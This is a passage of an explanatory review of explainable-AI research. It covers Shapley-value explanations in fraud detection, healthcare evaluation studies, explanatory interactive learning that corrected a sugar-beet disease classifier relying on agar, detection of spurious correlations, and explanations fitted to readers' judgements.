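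Suppose a fraud model gives two points for every €100 spent and 20 points for a new device. A payment of €1,000 from a new device scores 40. If the explanation software fills in missing features with zeros (no money spent, no new device), the amount and the device each get 20 points. If it draws them from past payments, which average €800 and come from a new device one time in ten, the starting score is 18, the amount gets 4 points and the device gets 18. Both explanations add up to 40, but an analyst will think from the first that the amount mattered as much as the device, and from the second that it hardly mattered.

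In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter to the people who read the explanations. They compared eight versions of the explanations with one another and with no explanation. Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

| Version | How it fills in missing features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
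|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Sets them to zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | Sets them to their averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | Picks any value in a set range with equal probability | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Copies them together from a past case | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | Copies each from a different past case | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Copies them from past cases similar to this one | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
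| Counterfactual | Takes them from an altered case that gets a different answer | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | Copies them from past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The numbers are odds ratios. For confidence and accuracy, 1 means no difference from having no explanation, so 1.58 means the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater. In the clarity results, 1 is the average of all the explanations.

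### More confident, but no more accurate

The 37 participants made 3,735 decisions, about 100 each. The cases came from five datasets: card payments, two sets of credit applications, personal records for predicting income, and health measurements from pregnant women. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the underlying data. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

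No version reliably improved accuracy or saved time on the slowest cases, but the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions substantially raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call this a severe risk of automation bias, their term for overreliance. They have not yet demonstrated harm, because they did not report how often people accepted the model's wrong answers, and the more confident participants were not measurably less accurate. In a real fraud team, though, a confident analyst might be less likely to look up another record or ask a colleague.

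The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The published standard error for the joint-marginal version implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. For someone who is right 75% of the time without an explanation, that means accuracy of about 71% to 84% with one. The study therefore found no evidence of a benefit, but it cannot rule out a useful one.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Nearly half rated their machine learning knowledge as high, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. For every dataset, at least 60% of the people who worked on it were not particularly familiar with its subject. The professionals were about 12% faster on typical cases but not significantly more accurate. These results mostly describe technically minded people working outside their own field, so they are weaker evidence about professionals than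 the JAMA study.

Another problem is that the explanations were estimates. Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate in a live payment system, so the team trained small neural networks to estimate all eight versions in the same way. From this they conclude that differences between versions come from the definitions and not from estimation errors. However, the networks identified the most important feature only 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, compared with at least 80% for the others. These two versions also raised confidence most, so people may have gained the most confidence from the least accurate estimates.

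A control with deliberately wrong explanations would help show whether their content matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included this kind of control in ten cases. The researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, so that each contribution belonged to the wrong feature, and did not tell the doctors. If shuffled reasons raise confidence as much as real ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

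### Automatic metrics against people's judgements

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also scored the eight versions with five automatic metrics. The deletion and insertion scores measure how the model's certainty changes as features are removed or restored in order of importance. Sparsity measures how concentrated the explanation is on a few features. The other two measure how stable the explanation is under small changes to the case, and how much it changes when the model's decision changes.

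The versions with the best scores were often the most confusing. Filtered conditional came first on sparsity, insertion and response to a changed decision, but people rated it significantly less clear than average. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. Joint-marginal, which people found clearest, did not come first on any of the five measures.

The researchers then checked whether the metrics predicted people's responses to individual cases, controlling for case difficulty and the person's experience. None of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. This is only limited evidence against the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use, because the screen always showed four features. Sparsity changed the relative lengths of the bars but not the number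 of things to read.

They did not test whether the metrics predicted accuracy, and there was little to predict because no version measurably changed it. Confidence is also a doubtful way to judge a metric, because a good explanation of a bad prediction should make people less confident. The results do show that a company cannot use these metrics to choose the version its analysts will find clearest.

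### What professionals add and what vignettes leave out

The JAMA result is informative because the participants were clinicians, who know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. Crowd workers might have missed the significance of a heatmap over bone simply because they lacked that knowledge. The clinicians' failure shows that people who have the right knowledge do not always apply it to an explanation.

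Professionals also know the consequences of different mistakes. A fraud analyst who blocks a genuine payment annoys a customer, while one who approves a payment made with a stolen card loses money. An accuracy score misses this difference because it counts both errors equally. Decision time also matters. In the Shapley study, the zero baseline made typical decisions about 16% slower, a considerable delay for a team with a long queue of payments to review.

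Vignettes let professionals use their knowledge but remove most of the consequences of their decisions. A clinician taking a survey cannot examine the patient, order another test or wait to see whether a treatment works, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

The survey also made bad advice unusually common, since half of the AI-assisted vignettes used a biased model. In a hospital, a model might be wrong mainly about one group, such as patients over 80. Average accuracy could then rise even as those patients received worse diagnoses. Clinicians who use a model for months might also learn its weaknesses, which would be hard to do from three vignettes.

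*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment closer to practice. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They reviewed the data and examined a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. This setting restores the physical examination and the need to choose a treatment, but no real patient is at risk.

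### What healthcare studies measure

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies that used a working AI model and tested its explanations on people. They found the studies by searching five databases in May 2024. Participants in 75 of the studies included people with formal medical training, so a lack of professionals is a smaller problem in this field than what researchers ask them.

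| What the studies measured | Number of studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence in the decision | 22 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted two studies of reliance, which they define as willingness to hand control of a task to the machine. They put studies of whether an explanation changed people's decisions in a separate category, so more than two studies looked at whether people followed the AI. The reviewers suggest that reliance is rarely measured partly because most studies test a prototype once, while people come to rely on a system through repeated use. It is also unclear who is responsible when a clinician follows an AI's advice and the patient is harmed.

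Researchers measured understanding more often than anything else, but they usually relied on participants' own ratings of it. Only two studies used questionnaires to test whether participants understood how the model worked. This is a serious gap because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Clinicians who said they understood a heatmap could still have missed the age bias.

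Many of the studies were also too small to detect modest effects. The studies averaged 34.5 participants, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Only six of those 21 listed sample size as a limitation. When so few professionals are available, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend detailed interviews rather than a statistical test. Interviews might also have shown what clinicians thought the heatmaps meant, which accuracy scores do not measure.

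### From prototypes to live use

Evidence from everyday practice is still limited. A special report described in Medical Economics' *JAMA medicine is flying blind on AI* (2025) found that AI was already in use across most of health care, but evidence of its real-world value was relatively scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. These eight ranged from surveys and controlled experiments to prospective deployments, in which researchers follow a system as clinicians use it. For fraud detection, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues connected an isolated test system to a real review process, but note that their controlled setting could not show how analysts adapt over time.

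A live trial could compare the same AI with and without explanations over several months, recording whether clinicians or analysts catch its errors and what happens to the patients or payments. It would also need to report results separately for groups the model may treat badly, since an overall average could hide harm to them.

Hospitals can check a model for bias across many patients instead of relying on clinicians to discover it one patient at a time. Jabbour recommends careful validation before deployment. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests using global explanations to check whether features such as age or race have too much influence, and comparing the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions. A clinician looking at one heatmap from the biased pneumonia model sees only a bright patch over bone, but an auditor who compared hundreds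 of patients could see the model's ratings jump at age 80.

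## Correcting a plant-disease classifier by correcting its explanations

An audit can reveal that a pneumonia model relies on age, but someone still has to remove the flaw. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) removed such a flaw from a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves. The network's answers were almost perfect, partly because it used the jelly the leaves were lying on. A plant scientist saw this in its heatmaps, and the team retrained it to ignore the jelly.

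### Leaves on agar

Cercospora leaf spot is a fungal disease. The team sprayed plants with the fungus's spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They imaged each disc daily for five days with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, some of them infrared, instead of the three in an ordinary colour picture. This produced 2,410 samples, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from infected ones. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

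The researchers trained one network on the hyperspectral images and another on colour versions of them. They kept all the images of each disc together in either the training data or the test data, so neither network could score well by recognising individual discs. Balanced accuracy was 99% for the hyperspectral network and 89% for the colour one.

The team found 99% accuracy suspicious for such a difficult task. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for the hyperspectral test images and grouped similar ones with software. On healthy leaves, the heatmaps covered large areas of the leaf. On infected leaves, they highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements showed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so the network had found a real difference that would be useless in a field.

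### The correction loop

The team used explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had proposed in a preprint before the conference version appeared in 2019. It builds on active learning, in which a program picks the examples that a model would learn most from and asks a person to label them. Each round has four steps:

1. The program chooses an example, often one the model is unsure about.
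2. It shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation, such as LIME's highlighted patches.
3. The person corrects the prediction or the explanation if necessary.
4. The program adds the correction to the training data and updates the model.

If the prediction is wrong, the person only supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered. Ordinary active learning cannot handle this second case, because confirming the label "infected" does not train the network to stop using the agar.

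In the plant study, a plant physiologist looked at the heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team then simulated her corrections by marking everything outside the leaf in every training image. All the feedback came from this one rule rather than from correcting images one at a time, so it took very little work. The study does not show how well the loop works when an expert has to judge each image separately.

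### Two ways to use a correction

The first way is to add counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the marked part altered and the label unchanged. For an infected leaf, the copies might replace the agar with random values but keep the label "infected", which makes the agar a less useful clue. This works with any kind of model, but the replacement must not correlate with the label. Teso and Kersting suggest, as one option, taking the replacement from another example of the same class. That would fail here, because agar from another infected leaf would contain the same clue.

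Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each training picture had a grey patch in one corner whose shade depended on the type of clothing, while the patches in the test pictures had random shades. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

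The second way is to change the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. It normally measures how wrong the model's answers are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for being sensitive to the marked region. Apart from a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss for one picture is

$$L = -\log \hat{y}_{\text{true}} + \lambda \sum_{d} \left( A_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2$$

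Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and $\hat{y}_{\text{true}}$ is its probability for the correct class. $A_d$ is 1 if the person marked pixel $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the pixel $x_d$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a picture of an infected leaf has only four pixels, and training could produce either of two networks. One relies mainly on the agar and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, while the other relies mainly on the leaf and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8.

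| Pixel | Marked irrelevant ($A_d$) | Gradient in the agar network | Gradient in the leaf network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased spot | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Healthy tissue | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Agar | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Agar | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the last two rows count towards the penalty. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25 for the agar network and 0.1 × (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.005 for the leaf network. The first term of the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105 for the agar network and −log 0.8 = 0.223 for the leaf network. Training on this term alone would favour the agar network because it is more confident in the right answer. Adding the penalty brings the totals to 0.355 and 0.228, so training favours the leaf network instead.

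Researchers usually choose a setting like $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on data held out from training. This doesn't work here because the held-out data usually contains the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two terms are about the same size. They tried this on handwritten digits with grey corner patches like those in the clothing pictures. The patches had reduced a network's test accuracy from 96% to 55%, and the penalty restored it to about normal.

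The penalty avoids inventing replacement pixels, but it requires a model with gradients, which rules out decision trees. Also, a small gradient shows only that a slight change to the agar would not affect the network's answer, and a complete change still might. To find out whether a correction worked, researchers have to change the marked region and check whether the answer changes.

### Accuracy after the correction

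Schramowski and colleagues used the penalty but applied it to gradients in the network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. They then tested the hyperspectral networks on the original images and on versions with a uniform background.

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
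| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The drop from 99% to 95% is not a concern because the original test images still contained the clue that the correction was meant to make the network ignore. The most informative result is in the third row, where the images lacked their usual background. The original network did no better than guessing on them, while the corrected one was right 82% of the time.

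The corrected network's heatmaps also highlighted the spots on infected leaves. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty acted directly on the gradients used to compute those heatmaps, and the team chose $\lambda$ by inspecting the heatmaps. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the uniform backgrounds may have been too unlike its training images.

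The correction did not fully work for the colour network. The team tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none gave acceptable heatmaps in all five training runs. A penalty can discourage a network from using the wrong features, but the data must contain better features for it to use instead. The hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which the colour images don't include.

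### The effect on trust

The trust experiment used a much simpler task. Its 106 participants watched a simulated AI learn to classify grids of nine black or white squares, where the rule was that both top corners had to be white. They did not correct any explanations. The AI's accuracy rose to 100% over 30 grids. One group saw only the AI's answers and the correct ones. The other two also saw red dots on the two squares that supposedly mattered most. The dots settled on the correct corners for one of these groups and on a wrong pair of squares for the other.

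Trust that the AI had learned the right rule rose significantly in the group without explanations and the group with correct ones, but not in the group with wrong explanations, even though the answers were the same. The group with wrong explanations also trusted the AI significantly less at the end than either of the others. Correct explanations did not significantly increase final trust compared with no explanations.

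A smaller study by Teso and Kersting had similar results. Of 17 students, 35% thought the AI had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, 65% when they saw correct ones, and 12% when they saw wrong ones.

These participants noticed wrong explanations, unlike most of the clinicians who saw heatmaps from biased pneumonia models. But the participants' task was easier, because they knew the rule in advance and could compare it with two dots on a tiny grid. Neither study measured whether trust recovers after someone corrects a model, which a plant scientist who had caught the network using agar would need to know.

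### Training towards the right evidence

Counterexamples and penalties discourage a model from using the marked parts and leave it free to use anything else. Other methods train it to use evidence that people consider important. Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) did this with expert-edited attention maps in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, and tested the method on three image datasets.

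Researchers can train text classifiers on the same kind of human rationales that others use to evaluate explanations. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) reports that this improved classification and that the model could also pick out the sentences that influenced it most. For one medical trial, it correctly chose a statement that the study was double blind. MARTA, a 2021 method by Arous and colleagues, trains a text classifier on crowd workers' rationales while estimating how reliable each worker is.

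In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Mechanical Turk workers judged that a model trained on human rationales gave better explanations for its decisions. This suggests that the explanations became more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) examines how much such training reduces performance, and argues that pursuing plausibility is not an ethical problem.

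Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, worked on a much larger scale, comparing 84 image classifiers with data on which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object and how they use them. The more accurate classifiers tended to be less like people, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that this trade-off appeared in all three human datasets, including one called ClickMe. Fel and colleagues then developed the "neural harmonizer", a training routine that uses human importance maps, and report that it made networks both more accurate and more similar to people.

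Training a network to use the same evidence as people makes sense for everyday objects, which people recognise easily, but it would have been riskier for the leaves. The plant scientists knew that agar was irrelevant, but they did not know what early infection looks like in infrared light. If they had marked only the visible spots as important, they would have discouraged the network from using signs of disease that people can't see. About half of the infected samples had no visible spots.

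### Flaws that nobody suspects

All of these corrections depend on someone knowing what is wrong or what the right evidence is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that the user does not already suspect. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal to training pictures of only one class, such as X-rays of children's hands before puberty. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other pictures changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

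The researchers tested attribution methods, TCAV, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew which signal to look for and used pictures that contained it, attributions highlighted the tag and the stripes. TCAV also detected both when tested for them specifically. Neither approach reliably detected the blur. Attributions also often highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it.

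To simulate a user who knows nothing about the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions from flawed and normal models on pictures without it. They conclude that the attributions would not reveal the flaw, but their figures are less clear. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. So the two models' maps did differ, but a user with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with, and a difference alone doesn't show that a tag caused it.

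They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the other did not. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifiers:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
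| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the flawed classifiers. But among people without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. The explanations seem to have made people doubtful without convincing them that anything was wrong. The medians are also rather erratic, since people who had a warning but no explanations rated the flawed classifiers higher than the normal ones, 4 against 3.

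The plant study is consistent with these results. Nobody had told the scientists about the agar, but it was visible in every image and they knew it was not part of the leaf, whereas the simulated user in the Adebayo study saw only pictures without the signal. If the infected leaves had instead been slightly brighter because of the lighting, the heatmaps would have highlighted leaf tissue and looked reasonable, and marking the background as irrelevant would not have helped.

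Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a flaw even when people cannot see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained another classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a flawed or a normal network. On one set of shapes, this classifier was right at least 98% of the time from heatmaps alone, including those for pictures without the signal. On the other set, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

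This is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but it does not solve the user's problem. The second classifier learned from networks with the same planted signal, so the people who trained it already knew about the signal. A hospital with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it could not produce those training examples.

Ross and colleagues had already proposed a method that does not require anyone to suspect a particular feature. It trains a network, marks the features that network relied on most as irrelevant, trains another network that is penalised for using them, and repeats. An expert then compares the resulting networks, which use different evidence. On the digits with grey patches, the second network recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the patches, although some later networks began to use them again. Choosing between networks is probably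 easier than noticing a flaw in a single heatmap, but the expert still has to recognise which one uses better evidence.

Newer methods search for suspicious features automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on examples that contain a feature but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier gives the usual label to these examples more often than to examples without the feature, the method tests the feature further with edited texts. In the newsgroup data from the LIME paper, these examples would be Christian messages that contained "Posting", which make up only about two in every thousand training messages. The test therefore has the least data when a spurious feature is almost perfectly tied to a label.

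*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for spurious features in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, and a person still has to decide whether to remove the features it finds.

### How much feedback, and how accurate

The amount of feedback needed depends partly on how training uses it. In an experiment with small coloured grids, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one valid rule to another. They needed only 50 if every training batch included some marked examples. Marks can also reduce the training data needed. When they marked every pixel except the four that mattered for one rule, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without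 marks.

The gradient penalty may not be the most efficient way to use feedback. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compared its own training method with a gradient penalty and with training without explanations, using three datasets with strong spurious features. Its method did best on all three at every training size.

Wrong feedback can undo a correction. Suppose the person in the four-pixel example also mistakenly marks the diseased spot as irrelevant. The penalty rises by 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016 for the agar network and by 0.1 × 1.3² = 0.169 for the leaf network. The total losses become 0.371 and 0.397, so training favours the agar network again.

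Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to counterexamples from unreliable corrections, but they assumed perfect corrections in their own tests. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) investigates whether the order in which people see explanations affects them, within a session and between sessions. The explanations can also be wrong. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites Teso's warning that post hoc explanations can be fragile and unfaithful. An expert may then correct a reason the model never used.

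### Larger models

Researchers are still applying explanatory interactive learning to specialised classifiers, as in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026). Larger models have more possible flaws than people can check by hand. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used people and a model together to verify 194 examples of spurious correlations for a benchmark of models that process both images and text. Generating the 3,880 images used to test these examples cost only $310.40, so the human checking was probably harder to scale.

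*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) replaces most of the human inspection with a language model. It splits the last four layers of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, into 4,096 components and describes each one with a few concepts. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the procedure switches off every component that scores 3 or more. The researchers used this to make CLIP rely less on the background when classifying birds. They had to know beforehand that the background was the problem, so the objection about unknown flaws still applies.

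Removing a feature from a general-purpose model can also cause problems elsewhere. A model should not rely on the background to identify a bird's species, but the background is good evidence of where the photograph was taken. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that spurious correlations are widespread in CLIP. It removes them from a separate representation built on CLIP's output and leaves CLIP unchanged. This requires no retraining, and other applications can still use the background.

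## Fitting an explanation to the person who reads it

The plant scientist's corrections changed the network, but researchers can also use people's judgements to change only the explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bases its approach on how people explain things to one another. Someone describing a fatal car crash might mention that the driver was drunk and leave out dozens of other causes. LIME doesn't tailor its explanations to the reader in this way, so its list of important words can include "this" and "to".

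### Learning which words a reader finds relevant

In this method, people first say which features they consider relevant to the task in a small sample of cases. A second model, the "belief prediction model", learns from these answers and predicts which features the reader would find relevant in a new case. The display then emphasises those features.

Lai and colleagues tried this on film reviews, which participants had to judge as positive or negative with help from a classifier. They trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly. LIME picked the ten words that mattered most to each prediction, and the display coloured them blue for positive and red for negative.

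Participants gave input on ten reviews, either by writing down the words they thought indicated the sentiment or by agreeing or disagreeing with each word LIME highlighted. The researchers trained a logistic regression on roughly 100 labels per person. It represents each word by a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, so a person who chose "excellent" would probably see "superb" emphasised too. As examples of irrelevant words, the researchers used random words the person had not chosen. They did not rely on rejected words because people tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall verdict, even when it was coloured correctly.

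The display greyed out the words that the second model predicted were irrelevant. Hiding them would have looked cleaner but removed information about how the classifier worked.

### Better decisions on one set of reviews

In the first experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the classifier was wrong about half of them. One group saw all of LIME's highlights, and the other two groups saw highlights filtered by their own input. Filtering had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. People with filtered highlights found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because giving input was extra work.

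How people were asked made a large difference to what they supplied. Those who criticised LIME's highlights approved an average of 52 different words, while those who wrote down their own gave only 11, most of them positive. The filters built from the shorter lists often greyed out "best" and "like". Even the filters built from criticism often greyed out "not" and "bad", which are relevant to a film review.

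Most of the participants' mistakes came from two of the 20 reviews, so the researchers ran a second experiment with randomly chosen reviews. They also replaced the personal filters with a single one, trained on the majority opinion of the people who had criticised LIME's highlights. The 161 new participants gave no input. These are the results for the two groups who saw random reviews:

| | All highlights | Filtered highlights |
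|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong advice followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the other published figures, since the classifier was right about half the reviews. It shows that people rejected more of the classifier's bad advice and kept following its good advice, rather than becoming more suspicious of it in general. The think-first designs for choosing meal ingredients apparently failed to achieve this.

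Lai and colleagues think this happened because most people know which words express an opinion about a film. When the classifier was wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. They doubt that input from people who know little about a task would have the same effect.

The improvement is less certain than the table suggests. Two other groups in the second experiment judged the original 20 reviews, and the filter again did not help them, so the evidence for the gain comes from only about 80 people. Neither experiment included a group that saw the classifier's answer without an explanation, so the filter may only have reduced the harm done by LIME's irrelevant highlights. Bansal and colleagues had found that a confidence score helped people judge reviews about as much as highlighted words did.

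Perceived understanding rose in both experiments, but participants only rated their agreement with one sentence about how well they understood the AI and were not asked to predict its answers. Usefulness ratings did not rise in the second experiment, which suggests that people in the first had liked the AI more because they had some control over it.

### Choosing the model that people can use fastest

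A filtered explanation still describes the same complicated model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's responses to choose the model itself. Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data, so they looked for the one whose answers people could work out most quickly. Their objective was

$$\max_M \; p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

where $X$ is the data and $M$ is a model. They defined $p(X \mid M)$ so that any model above an accuracy threshold scores well. The other term, $p(M)$, is a prior, which in statistics expresses a preference among models before anyone looks at the data. Researchers usually write such a preference as a formula that favours, for example, small trees. Lage and colleagues measured it with people instead. For an input $x$, a model's score is

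$$\max\bigl(0,\; T_{\max} - \bar{t}(x, M)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{t}(x,M)$ is the average time people take to work out the model's answer and $T_{\max}$ is a cap. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. The prior $p(M)$ is proportional to the average score over many inputs.

Testing hundreds of models on people would be too expensive, so the team tested only some and estimated the results for the rest. They trained 500 decision trees for each of two tasks, predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and kept only the accurate ones. People then tested one tree at a time. After each test, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimated how long people would take with each untested tree, based on its similarity to the tested ones. It also estimated how uncertain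 each prediction was.

People next test the tree with the lowest estimated time minus uncertainty. Suppose tree A has an estimate of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has an estimate of 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Their values are 18 and 16, so people test tree B. It looks slightly slower, but it has a better chance of being very fast.

Nobody can follow a neural network by hand, so the method builds a small decision tree around each input and times how long people take to follow it. It needs human tests only for inputs near the boundary between two answers. Around any other input, the network's answer does not vary, so there is nothing to explain and the input gets the maximum score. The team tested this part only in simulations.

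Nine machine learning researchers tested the mushroom trees and seven tested the income trees. Each run covered ten trees, with eight questions per tree. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice probably explains little of this, since someone who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search tended to select trees with few nodes and short paths for mushrooms, but trees with few features for income. Neither tendency had been built into the search, so a fixed rule such as "use the smallest tree" might have worked well for one task and badly for the other.

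With so few people, none of the differences was statistically significant. In an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, workers took 31.6 seconds on average with one tree and 30.9 with another that had longer paths, and the responses varied so much that a full search would have cost about $1,000. Lage and colleagues concluded that such tests should use the model's intended users, who are likely to be more patient and more familiar with the task.

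### What slows readers down

Members of the same group then studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect the recommendation.

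The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts the reader had to handle. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. For example, the rules might define "bad mood" as "grumpy or tired" and then use that name, or they might repeat "grumpy or tired" each time. The table gives the estimated effect, in seconds, on the time people took to answer correctly.

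| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +7.9 | +13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Adding a new concept slowed people down as much as adding five or six lines. New concepts and naming them had significant effects in both settings. Length had a significant effect in only one, and repetition in neither. Repeated conditions hardly slowed anyone down, which matters for algorithms that try to make rules readable by reducing the overlap between them.

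Naming concepts slowed readers down, which is surprising because names make rules shorter. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers had to find the definition before they could apply the rule. They also wondered whether familiar concepts would be easier. Every concept about the aliens was new to readers, whereas a bank employee does not need to look up "debt".

More complex rules did not make people measurably less accurate, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The experiments also excluded many people who might have struggled. Of the 900 Mechanical Turk workers recruited, only 367 passed the practice questions and remained in the analysis.

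### Building in what experts know

If unfamiliar concepts slow people down, an explanation might work better when it uses concepts from the reader's own field. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tried this with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they relate. A loan ontology, for example, records that an applicant is a kind of person and that gender is a quality.

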